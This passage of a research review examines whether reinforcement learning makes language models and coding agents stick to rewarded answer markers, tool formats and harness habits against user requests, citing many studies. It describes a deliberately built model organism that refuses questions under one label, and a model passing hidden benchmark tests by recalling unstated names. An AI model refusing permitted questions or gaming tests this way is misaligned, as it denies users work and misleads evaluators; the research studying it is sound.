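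These results don't measure whether a model follows a request, and a ranked list requires more content than a single answer. But like the crossed evaluation, they show that a model can lose the ability to use one format while training on another, and that the loss varies widely.

### Almost no interference between JSON and XML

Chang and colleagues also looked for a case where the loss might not occur. They chose OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and two common data formats, JSON (values in named fields) and XML (values between tags). Before training, the model followed the JSON request in 97.42% of its responses and the XML request in 98.41%. As before, they trained one model on each format for 100 steps and asked each model for both formats, with three seeds.

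The interactions were 0.38, 0.30 and 0.68 points. In every run, the models followed the request they hadn't trained on slightly more often than the starting model did.

Good adherence at the start can't fully explain OLMo-2's result, because Qwen2.5-7B began at 95.45% adherence with `####` and still lost most of it in two runs. OLMo-2 may have held up because it could produce JSON and XML about equally well, or because of something in its earlier training unrelated to these formats. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it changed the model family and the conventions together. Training OLMo-2 on `####` and boxes, and Qwen2.5-7B on JSON and XML, would help separate them.

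### The requested marker with the wrong value

A model can use the requested marker and still write the wrong value after it. This became common when Chang and colleagues tested the seed-83 models, trained only on GSM8K, on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Many MATH-500 answers are fractions, negative numbers or algebraic expressions, while GSM8K answers are whole numbers. The table shows what a program would find after `####` when the prompt asked for the answer there.

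| Model | Correct value | Wrong or unreadable value | No value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 265 | 52 | 183 |
| Trained on `####` | 259 | 238 | 3 |
| Trained on boxes | 213 | 30 | 257 |

The `####`-trained model followed the request 99.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the starting model. It did not deliver correct answers any more often, because training had mainly replaced missing values with wrong ones.

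The `####`-trained model put the correct value in a box and an incorrect one after `####` in 67 of its 500 responses. The starting model did this three times and the box-trained model twice. One response contained a derivation of 6 + 9i, then that value in a box, then `#### 69`.

The errors follow the form of the training answers. On the 180 problems whose answer isn't a non-negative whole number, the starting model wrote nothing but digits after `####` in 3 cases, and the trained model did so in 159. Correct answers after `####` fell from 87 to 13 on these problems and rose from 178 to 246 on the other 320. The model had apparently learned to write digits after `####`, which is narrower than the prompt's convention of copying its answer there. No test on GSM8K could have exposed the difference.

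Two more `####`-trained models, with seeds 84 and 85, did better on the strict measure, gaining 11.0 and 15.8 points over the starting model. But when graded with Math-Verify, all three lost 6.8 to 11.0 points of accuracy under the `####` request. When the prompt asked for a box, they scored within two points of the starting model, so they could still solve the problems.

For software that reads only the requested field, a wrong value is worse than none. An empty field can trigger an error message or a second attempt, but the software would accept `#### 69` as a normal result. High request adherence can therefore give false reassurance. Software can catch many of these cases by also reading any box in the response and comparing the two values. Among the `####`-trained model's 335 responses with two readable values, an automatic comparison found 96 disagreements, including 64 of the 67 cases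 described above. Some of the other 32 may be differences of notation. The starting model had no disagreements in 146 such responses.

### Larger models, longer training and stronger instructions

No other group seems to have repeated the crossed evaluation with `####` and boxes. *R³L* (2026), a paper on a different training method, reports a loosely similar comparison. After GRPO on harder mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K fell by 19.1 points when the prompt asked for answer tags and by 16.2 points when it asked for a box. Such similar losses look more like a general decline than a conflict between conventions, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

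The crossed evaluations cover models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters after 100 training steps. Chang and colleagues continued two runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 300 steps, but only to follow each model's progress on its own marker. Longer training could entrench the box further or produce more exceptions like seed 85.

Evidence about larger models is indirect. The trained 32-billion-parameter model that Lyu tested rarely boxed its answers when the prompt requested no format. This does not show whether the model would follow a request for a different convention, and its training recipe may have rewarded a marker other than the box.

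It is also unknown whether a more forceful request would restore adherence. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models as coding agents on 256 rules placed in different parts of their input. Every model complied less with rules that went against its default behavior. Rules in system prompts, project files and user messages generally prevailed over rules in descriptions of tools and skills. This suggests that a request's placement can matter, but the study compares finished models, not the same model before and after training. It also doesn't show whether a system message asking for `####` would have worked on the four models that kept returning to the box.

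## What happens when real users state their own conventions?

The models that kept boxing their answers failed a narrow test. Every prompt was a textbook problem with one format request, which differed from the training prompt by only a few words. People who use a chatbot, or build software on one, make format requests in more varied ways.

### How real requests differ from training prompts

A user who asks "I've got 3 trays of 6 rolls, is that enough for 20 people?" doesn't request a format. A box around 18 would add clutter without breaking any instruction, and in an app that doesn't render typesetting commands, the user would see a stray `\boxed{18}`. Other users state their own convention, such as putting the total first and in bold. Some combine several, such as one sentence in lower case with no commas, so a habit can break one condition even when the response meets the others.

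Developers often pass a model's response to another program, which may be able to parse only the format they specified. If the model uses a different format, the error may go unnoticed until, for example, a figure is missing from an invoice. In RLVR, by contrast, the prompts may state the same convention thousands of times, and the program that reads the answer is always the grader.

### What would count as evidence of transfer?

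As in the crossed evaluation, researchers would need to know which form the reward favored, test the same model before and after training, and check that the failures take the rewarded form. A control run that didn't reward form would rule out other effects of training.

Such a comparison is rarely possible with a released model. The model has usually been through pretraining, imitation of written examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, and any of these could have taught it to use bullet points when a user asked for none. A hidden system message could also be responsible, or the request may have lost its influence over the course of a long response. A model's failure to follow the request therefore isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

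The scoring software can record a failure that no user would see. IFEval, a widely used test, consists of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a default scoring setup that applies these checks to a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. If a user asks for no commas, one comma in the reasoning counts as a violation even when the answer has none. The reasoning was therefore removed before the paper's own models were scored.

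### Instructions attached to mathematics problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that adds format instructions to 420 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. The instructions come from a set of 15 constraints on length, language, keywords, punctuation, capital letters, layout, and how a response begins or ends. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The main score is the share of responses that meet every constraint, whether or not the answer is right.

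The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.7%. Model size explained little of the variation, since a 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%. Reinforcement learning alone didn't explain it either. Qwen3-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B were both trained with it, but they scored 43.8% and 15.5%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained without the usual instruction tuning, which may matter more.

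Fu and colleagues also trained four models, which allows a comparison before and after training. One recipe trained models to imitate long solutions from another reasoning model, and another used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. A variant of the GRPO recipe added a reward of 0.1 for using special reasoning tags. The table shows the share of responses that met every constraint.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation | GRPO | GRPO with tag reward |
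|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them less likely to follow instructions. Compliance fell in all four models under plain GRPO, but only Qwen2.5-7B had a large drop, from 67 fully compliant responses to 44. The other three dropped by two, four and eight responses out of 420, which could easily be chance. All four models started with so few compliant responses that there was little room for a decline. Imitation reduced compliance more than GRPO did in three of the four models, and by about the same amount in the other.

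The reward for tags didn't worsen instruction-following, and Qwen2.5-7B followed more instructions with it. But few of the requested constraints conflict with the tags. MathIF doesn't test whether a model uses a rewarded answer marker when the user requests a different one, so it can't confirm or contradict the crossed evaluation.

Two further experiments suggest that many of these failures come from losing track of the request rather than from a competing habit. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but average accuracy in mathematics fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

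Repeating the instruction at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder might also help a model resist a habit, so this result isn't conclusive, but it does show that the model could follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring.

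### Does reasoning first help or hurt?

A simpler way to study the effect of reasoning is to change only the prompt, not the model's weights. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose conditions depend on one another. It compared the models' ordinary responses with their responses when told to reason step by step first.

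Reasoning lowered the IFEval score in 13 of the 14 models compared this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Every model's score also fell on ComplexBench. Training can't account for these drops, since the same weights produced both sets of responses. A released reasoning model could therefore score lower than its predecessor because it reasons, without having learned any new output convention.

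Li and colleagues then read the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome. Reasoning often hurt when a model planned the content carefully but forgot a word limit, or added a helpful remark after the phrase that was supposed to end the response. It helped with some constraints on form, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole response in quotation marks, and with requests that went against a default, such as leaving out the final punctuation mark.

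This last group is the most relevant to a rewarded convention, and another benchmark, *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), consists entirely of such requests. Its instructions reverse patterns that are common in training examples. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and language models grade the responses. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs or a list. Others ask for code without comments, sentences with an exact number of typing errors, or deliberately wrong answers.

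The eight categories cover more than form. In one, the model has to notice that a multiple-choice question has no correct option. The table therefore reports the two categories closest to output conventions separately from the overall score. All its scores are for the English questions.

| Model | Unusual formatting | Code without comments | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 68 | 83 | 76 |
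| GPT-5-high | 73 | 84 | 74 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 58 | 80 | 54 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22 | 85 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 29 | 69 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 29 | 67 | 40 |

Models that reason before answering generally did better overall. On unusual formatting, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 36 points higher than the Instruct version, which answers directly, though this category has only 41 English questions. But reasoning doesn't help with every request that goes against a habit. The Instruct version was better at leaving out comments, and DeepSeek's two models were equal on formatting.

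The two Qwen models also differ in their training. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running one of ByteDance's Doubao models with its reasoning mode on and off. The model did better with reasoning on in both languages. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model interpret an odd request, draft a response and catch violations before answering.

These results fit with those of Li and colleagues if reasoning makes a model more likely to fail to follow simple instructions but also better able to override a default. If so, reasoning might help a box-trained model write `####` when instructed to. Nobody seems to have tested this with the models from the crossed evaluation.

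The cause of the defaults remains uncertain. The first version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025) attributed them to supervised fine-tuning, because annotators write the example answers to an idealized standard. The abstract of the later version refers more broadly to alignment training. Neither version compares a model before and after a particular training stage, so the benchmark can't show whether the defaults come from imitating examples or from reinforcement learning. Reasoning models have often had extensive reinforcement learning, so their better scores are evidence against the idea that such training always makes a model rigid.

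### Newer models

All the scores in that table are from 2025 models, and newer models have improved. ByteDance Seed's page about the Seed2.0 series lists Inverse IFEval scores from 69.3 to 80.9 for nine models. The highest overall scores in Zhang and colleagues' results were 75.7 in English and 76.5 in Chinese. The two sets of results may not use the same grading setup, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the lowest-scoring of the nine newer models would have been near the top in 2025.

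The results of *Harness-IF* on frontier models show that the conflict can persist even when scores rise. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) also treats the problem as unfinished, listing complex instruction following among the challenges the series addresses.

### A rewarded style that reached ordinary conversations

None of these benchmarks tracks how a particular reward affects a model's behavior with real users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) does this for a verbal habit, explaining why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including an explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins". These examples are anecdotes, but OpenAI's counts come from its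 own traffic.

The source was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system message asked for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI examined its training data and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with creature words above other outputs for the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

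Training applied this reward only to prompts with the Nerdy system message. But as creature words became more common under that message, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. Supervised fine-tuning may have reinforced it, because the company found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Outputs from one model can serve as training examples for the next, so a habit can outlast the reward that started it. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

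If training triples the use of a word, users will notice a rise from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100, but probably not a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The same reasoning may apply to boxes. In the crossed evaluation, the starting model already put a box in 7% of its responses to `####` requests, and one training run raised this to 94%, multiplying the odds of a box by about 200. If training multiplied the odds by the same amount in ordinary conversations, where a box had appeared in 1 in 10,000 responses before training, the rate would rise to only about 2%.

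This calculation assumes that training changes the odds equally in every setting, which no one has measured for boxes. But it suggests that a habit can spread widely and still be a nuisance mainly where it was already fairly common.

OpenAI's remedies included retiring the Nerdy personality, removing the reward and filtering the training data. It also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent, Codex. According to Mother Jones, the instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception for when creatures were clearly relevant. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model followed it.

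The case is strong evidence that a style rewarded under one prompt can reach users who never chose that prompt. It is weaker evidence about conventions that users state themselves, because the reward was for a personality rather than a machine-readable answer format, and most users hadn't asked for responses without goblins. OpenAI also describes an investigation of past training, not a controlled experiment with and without the reward. None of the studies discussed so far follows a rewarded answer convention, such as the box, from training into logged conversations with users.

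### Could the habit stay with benchmark-like prompts?

A model might also learn to use a convention only when a prompt looks like a benchmark question. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) shows how reinforcement learning can produce behavior that depends on such cues. In the title, a "conditional policy" is a complete way of responding that differs between kinds of prompt. The program of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference lists the paper under an earlier title, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.

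They first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters. The characters answered the same multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Each response began with the character's name. After this stage, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

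The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Across five runs, average accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions under label B, it fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the scientific knowledge, but training had made it respond as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions with label B.

In this experiment, the rewarded behavior, answering the question, stayed with the label used in training, while the phrase "I am Alice" spread to both labels even though the reward didn't depend on it. A stylistic habit can therefore spread more widely than the rewarded skill, at least in a model built to make this possible.

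Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which a language model chooses among fixed policies. Policy i has weight w_i and average reward r_i on the training prompts, and R is the average reward over all the policies. Training changes the score behind each weight in proportion to w_i × (r_i − R), the same rule Sinha and colleagues used for individual outputs.

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If two policies i and j both earn the highest reward, r*, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes as follows:

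rate of change of ln(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j) × (r* − R)

The more common of the two therefore extends its lead as long as weaker policies remain. The feedback here acts on whole patterns of behavior.

If every training prompt asks for a boxed answer, a policy that boxes every mathematical answer earns the same reward as one that does so only when asked. The equation predicts that whichever policy was more likely at the start of training will prevail, so a model that already writes plainly in ordinary conversation should continue to do so.

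The crossed evaluation doesn't fit this prediction well. The policy of boxing only on request had a large lead before training, yet it declined in four of the five runs with the box. Boxing everything may have earned slightly more reward during training, or the updates may have changed the policies themselves, which the equation holds fixed. Either way, following requests well before training doesn't guarantee that a model will box only on request afterward.

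Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is deliberately artificial. They built the conditional behavior into the model beforehand, and ordinary prompts don't carry labels. They found the same pattern in three other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and also when they replaced the labels with two sets of questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science. These results show what reinforcement learning can do once such policies exist, but not that ordinary training creates them.

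A further experiment is relevant to developers who respond to each complaint with more training. The researchers labeled questions with years and taught a model a mixture of policies, each of which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. If conventions behaved the same way, teaching a model to respect one newly reported format might do nothing for the next.

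Researchers could test answer markers directly and fairly easily. They could take the models from the crossed evaluation and change the prompts step by step, from a GSM8K problem to the same problem in a casual message, and then to a conversation where the number is only a detail. If the habit depends on benchmark-like prompts, the boxes should become rare as the prompts change. If it has become general, they should keep appearing even when the user asks for something else.

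## Do coding agents carry over names, file layouts and tool formats?

A coding agent has to follow many more output conventions than a model that boxes a number. It names functions, puts files in folders, and writes tool calls in the syntax its harness accepts. Tool syntax is the closer parallel to boxing an answer, because a model trained in one harness uses the same syntax in every attempt, while names and paths differ from task to task. But hidden tests can make the reward depend on names and paths too.

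### A correct fix that fails on an import

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI published a checked selection of 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check the agent's changes. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that existing features still work. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

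OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task's issue, a user points out that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The user would like the diagram to show `a : String` for a parameter written as `a: str = None`.

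Suppose an agent adds a function named `read_type_hint`, and the diagram comes out as the user wanted. The hidden test file contains this line:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The project's own fix introduced `get_annotation`, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. Python can't find the name in `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py` and stops with an import error before running any tests in the test file. The attempt would probably fail the same way if the agent had guessed the name but put the function in another file.

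### How common are such tests?

OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. "Narrow" tests, which enforced specific implementation details and rejected working solutions, affected 35.5%. Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which checked functionality that the description left out. One wide test came from a code change that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, although the task described only one of them.

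The Pylint task has a narrow test, so the 18.8% figure doesn't measure unstated names. The 35.5% figure covers names along with other implementation details.

Narrow tests affected 49 of the audited tasks, about 10% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name if it learned the name in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the suggestion that this parameter might have appeared around Django 4.1.

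OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It later retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and missing requirements are two of the four main problems. The second audit let reviewing agents inspect each project's code, since nearby code can often settle what a vague description leaves open. If every similar function in a file begins with `get_`, a careful engineer would use that prefix without being told.

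### What could training on unstated names teach?

Developers also build training tasks from real code changes and their tests. If a test imports a name the task doesn't state, a working solution that uses another name scores zero, just as a correct answer without a box does. But `get_annotation` is the right name for only one task, so rewarding it can't teach a model to use one name everywhere. It might teach the model to recall later versions of well-known projects, or to guess how a project's maintainers would name things. Recall would help mainly on the benchmark, while better guesses would also help users who want new code to match existing code. No published study seems to have separated these effects.

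A developer can avoid the problem by stating the required names in the task description. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from KwaiKAT, the coding-model team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes rewriting collected tasks this way. The team uses the reference fix and its tests to infer the required behavior and the interfaces, variables and data structures that a solution must respect, and lists them in the new description. The reward then depends on following the description instead of guessing.

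Giving the model more than the interface during training can lower its test scores. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, gave Qwen3.5-9B training hints that contained concrete code changes, including the names of variables, functions or classes. The model succeeded much more often during training, but when tested without hints it averaged 32.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% after ordinary GRPO. The hints had let it skip much of the search for relevant code and the decision about what to change, so the names alone may not have caused the lower score.

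### Do agents follow a project's own conventions?

Many projects state their conventions in a file that coding agents read at the start of a session, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 public repositories, explains that projects need these files because people learn a project's norms when others review their work, but an agent often starts without that history. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in such a file confirms that the agent obeyed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed without separate checking tools.

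Coding agents do not always follow project conventions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that changes proposed by agents need substantial revision to meet those conventions. It also cites Hora and Robbes, who found that agents added mocks (stand-ins for real components) in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% of other test commits. Written instructions can still have a strong effect. Gloaguen and colleagues, also cited there, found that agents used a tool far more often when the instruction file named it.

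These habits may not come from reinforcement learning. *ContextCov* (2026), a paper on checking instructions automatically, uses the example of the VS Code style guide, which omits the parentheses around a single parameter. An agent might write `(event) => ...` where the guide calls for `event => ...`, though both versions work. The paper suggests that an agent may have picked up the parentheses from pretraining, because they are common in published code. It illustrates this possible cause but does not measure it.

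*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file asked for another. Each new feature required four or five choices between the code's convention and the file's. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of choice, and each kind appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for one convention couldn't decide the overall result. As the title indicates, an outdated instruction file could override the surrounding code. A written request can therefore outweigh many visible examples of a different convention, at least in small projects with the two products tested, Claude Code and Codex CLI.

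That design varies the project but not the model's training. No published experiment appears to have trained agents on one naming or layout convention and then tested them with instructions to use another, as the crossed evaluation did with answer markers. Such an experiment could train two copies of a model on the same tasks but with different tests. One copy's tests would require `count_rolls` and a `results` folder, and the other's would require `countRolls` and an `output` folder. Each copy would then get an instruction file specifying the other's convention. The 40 projects would be a useful further test because they already contain requests in both directions.

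Without this experiment, we can't say that a benchmark's house style makes a released agent fail to follow `AGENTS.md`, or that it caused the default behaviors that lowered compliance in *Harness-IF*.

### Three kinds of harness overfitting

Developers have made stronger claims about tool formats. According to the KwaiKAT team, a model trained in one fixed harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. Its report describes three forms of this overfitting:

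- In format overfitting, the model keeps to one way of writing tool calls. After a change of protocol, the new harness fails to parse more of them.
- In context-structure overfitting, the model depends on the order in which the training harness arranges the history of the session, and it performs worse when that order changes.
- In control-flow overfitting, the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop. It then plans poorly in a harness that gives no such prompts.

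To address this, the team trained KAT-Coder-V2.5 in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and the much simpler mini-swe-agent. The harnesses differed in how the model wrote its tool calls (as structured objects, blocks of code or tagged text), how much of the session's history it saw, and how closely the harness guided its work. When preparing training data, the team also randomized tool names, argument conventions and output formats without changing what the tools did.

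Varying the accepted tool syntax makes sense because a model that always writes the same kind of call will often fail, which encourages it to read the current instructions. The team's reward also penalized malformed tool calls and calls written inside the model's reasoning.

But the report is a developer's account, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy, because it doesn't compare KAT-Coder-V2.5 with the same model trained in one harness. It says that parsing failures rise significantly after a change of protocol but doesn't give the rates. Its evaluations used Claude Code by default, which was also one of the training harnesses, so good scores there don't show that the model would work well in an unfamiliar harness.

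### A controlled study with four training harnesses

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an unfamiliar harness. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on examples of coding work, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, made through Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent.

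The two main versions were trained on the same recordings. One calculated GRPO's advantages separately within each harness, and the other pooled all attempts at a task across harnesses. Suppose four attempts at a task succeed in harness A and four fail in harness B. With separate groups, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With pooling, A's attempts get +1 each and B's get −1, so the model can learn from them, but training reinforces the use of A's tools along with the solution.

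The researchers tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, in the four training harnesses and a minimal fifth one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved, compared with the model before reinforcement learning.

| Advantages calculated | Four training harnesses | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|
| Within each harness | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Across all harnesses | +0.77 | +0.13 |

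Even the largest of these gains may be due to chance, because its 99% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.75 points. The 95% intervals for both results in the unseen harness also include zero. Le and colleagues therefore couldn't show that the training helped in a new harness, but they also couldn't rule out a modest gain or loss.

The choice of harness mattered much more than the training. Averaged over six versions of the model, the share of tasks solved ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. The corresponding spread between versions of the model was only 0.91 points. How often the model searched, edited or ran tests also varied considerably between harnesses, and reinforcement learning changed those frequencies much less.

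The 7.13 points don't measure overfitting, because the average includes the original Qwen3-8B, which had not trained on these recordings, and some harnesses may be harder for a small model to use. The study also had no version trained in only one harness, so it can't show whether variety reduces overfitting. It does show that variety alone doesn't guarantee a large gain that carries over to a new harness.

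### Removing the tools a model trained with

Tang and colleagues changed the harness during training. In their method, HarnessAdapt-RL, a stronger model reads the attempts of the model being trained, looks for recurring problems, and adds tools and automatic reminders to the harness. For example, when the weaker model began to skip tests late in training, the stronger model changed the tool that prepares the final submission to run the relevant tests automatically.

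Removing these additions after training lowered the solve rate by 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. These drops look like dependence on a familiar harness, but the researchers also trained a model in the basic harness alone, with the same kind of written guidance, and tested both models with and without the additions.

| Benchmark | Trained in | Basic harness | With added tools | Difference |
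|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Basic harness | 52.2% | 54.2% | 2.0 |
| Verified | Changing harness | 52.8% | 57.6% | 4.8 |
| Multilingual | Basic harness | 28.0% | 33.3% | 5.3 |
| Multilingual | Changing harness | 29.6% | 37.3% | 7.7 |
| Pro | Basic harness | 34.6% | 36.9% | 2.3 |
| Pro | Changing harness | 35.0% | 39.7% | 4.7 |

The added tools helped even the model that had never trained with them, so much of the drop after their removal reflects the loss of useful tools, which would affect any model. Training with the tools accounts for the rest: on each benchmark, removing them lowered the trained model's score by 2.4 to 2.8 points more than the other model's. This gap was statistically significant across the three benchmarks combined.

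Most of the models trained to box their answers became worse at following a request for `####`, but the model trained in the changing harness did slightly better in the basic harness than the model trained in it. It learned to use the added tools well without any visible loss elsewhere. However, each configuration had only one training run, so another run might give a different result. These figures also measure completed tasks, not whether the model wrote its tool calls correctly.

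### Renamed tools and a reversed order

A more direct test is to change one feature of the tools at a time. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, using tools that look up places, telephone numbers and prices rather than coding tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either by imitation of examples or by GRPO, with the GRPO reward weighted 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format. Under normal conditions, the untrained model answered 29% of the questions correctly, the imitation-trained model 82% and the GRPO-trained model 91%. The table shows the share of its normal accuracy that each model kept after each change. The second and third rows are averages over tests with three different tools.

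| Change | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results arrive in a different format | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| A tool's name becomes a random label | 76% | 79% | 94% |
| A message redirects the model to another tool | 79% | 70% | 98% |
| The required order of tools is reversed | 69% | 48% | 48% |

Reinforcement learning did not make the model dependent on a tool's name. The trained model handled random labels better than the untrained model did, and it nearly always adapted when a message instructed it to switch tools. The imitation-trained model often continued as if its original call had worked. Lv and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because reinforcement learning penalizes a model for ignoring an error, whereas their imitation examples contained only successful calls.

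The reversed order was much harder. For example, a model that had learned to call tool A and pass the result to tool B might now need B's result before it could call A. The GRPO-trained model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 43.6%, even though the documentation stated the new order. In many failures, both trained models acted as if the order from training still applied.

The ratios overstate the loss for a user. Under the reversed order, the GRPO-trained model was still about twice as accurate as the untrained model (43.6% versus 20.2%). Training added 62 points in the normal order and 23 in the reversed one, so a little over a third of the gain carried over. The model learned something general about using the tools, but it also learned a sequence that it applied even when the instructions contradicted it.

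The reversed order also requires a new plan, not just a new format. These results suggest that a trained sequence of steps may persist more strongly than a trained name. They come from one small model and 12 tools, and a larger coding agent might plan around such a change more easily.

### Gains in two unfamiliar harnesses

The strongest evidence that overfitting to a harness is not inevitable comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks in one simple harness, where the model worked only through a command line. They then tested it on six benchmarks, four in a similar harness and two in harnesses it had not used during this training.

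Scores rose on all six benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the model used an unfamiliar harness, Terminus 2, and its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where the tasks are to build complete software systems, it used Claude Code and solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. A model trained in a single harness can therefore improve in others too.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The 67.4% is another organization's public score. On a different benchmark, the researchers' own score for the starting model was 4.5 points below the public one, so the choice of baseline can matter, though probably not enough to explain a 14.6-point difference. The gain on SWE-Marathon is only four tasks, too few to rule out chance. Success rates could also hide problems with tool formats, since a model might write more faulty tool calls in a new harness and still solve more tasks.

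The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplied the 1,700 tasks. The company sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks produce broad improvements. Before training, the model could already solve two-thirds of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Terminus 2. The training only had to preserve that skill, which is easier than teaching a new tool format. The training was also fairly brief, with 216 updates to a small set of added weights, and a longer run might have changed the model's habits more.

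The tasks may matter as much as the harness. Tasks based on code repositories stated exact interfaces, output formats and restrictions, and hidden tests checked them. One coding task used to compare the models listed 20 requirements, including a component with two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The starting model wrote both functions but placed them outside the component, and failed 16 of the 137 tests of the new feature. The trained model put them inside the component and passed all 137.

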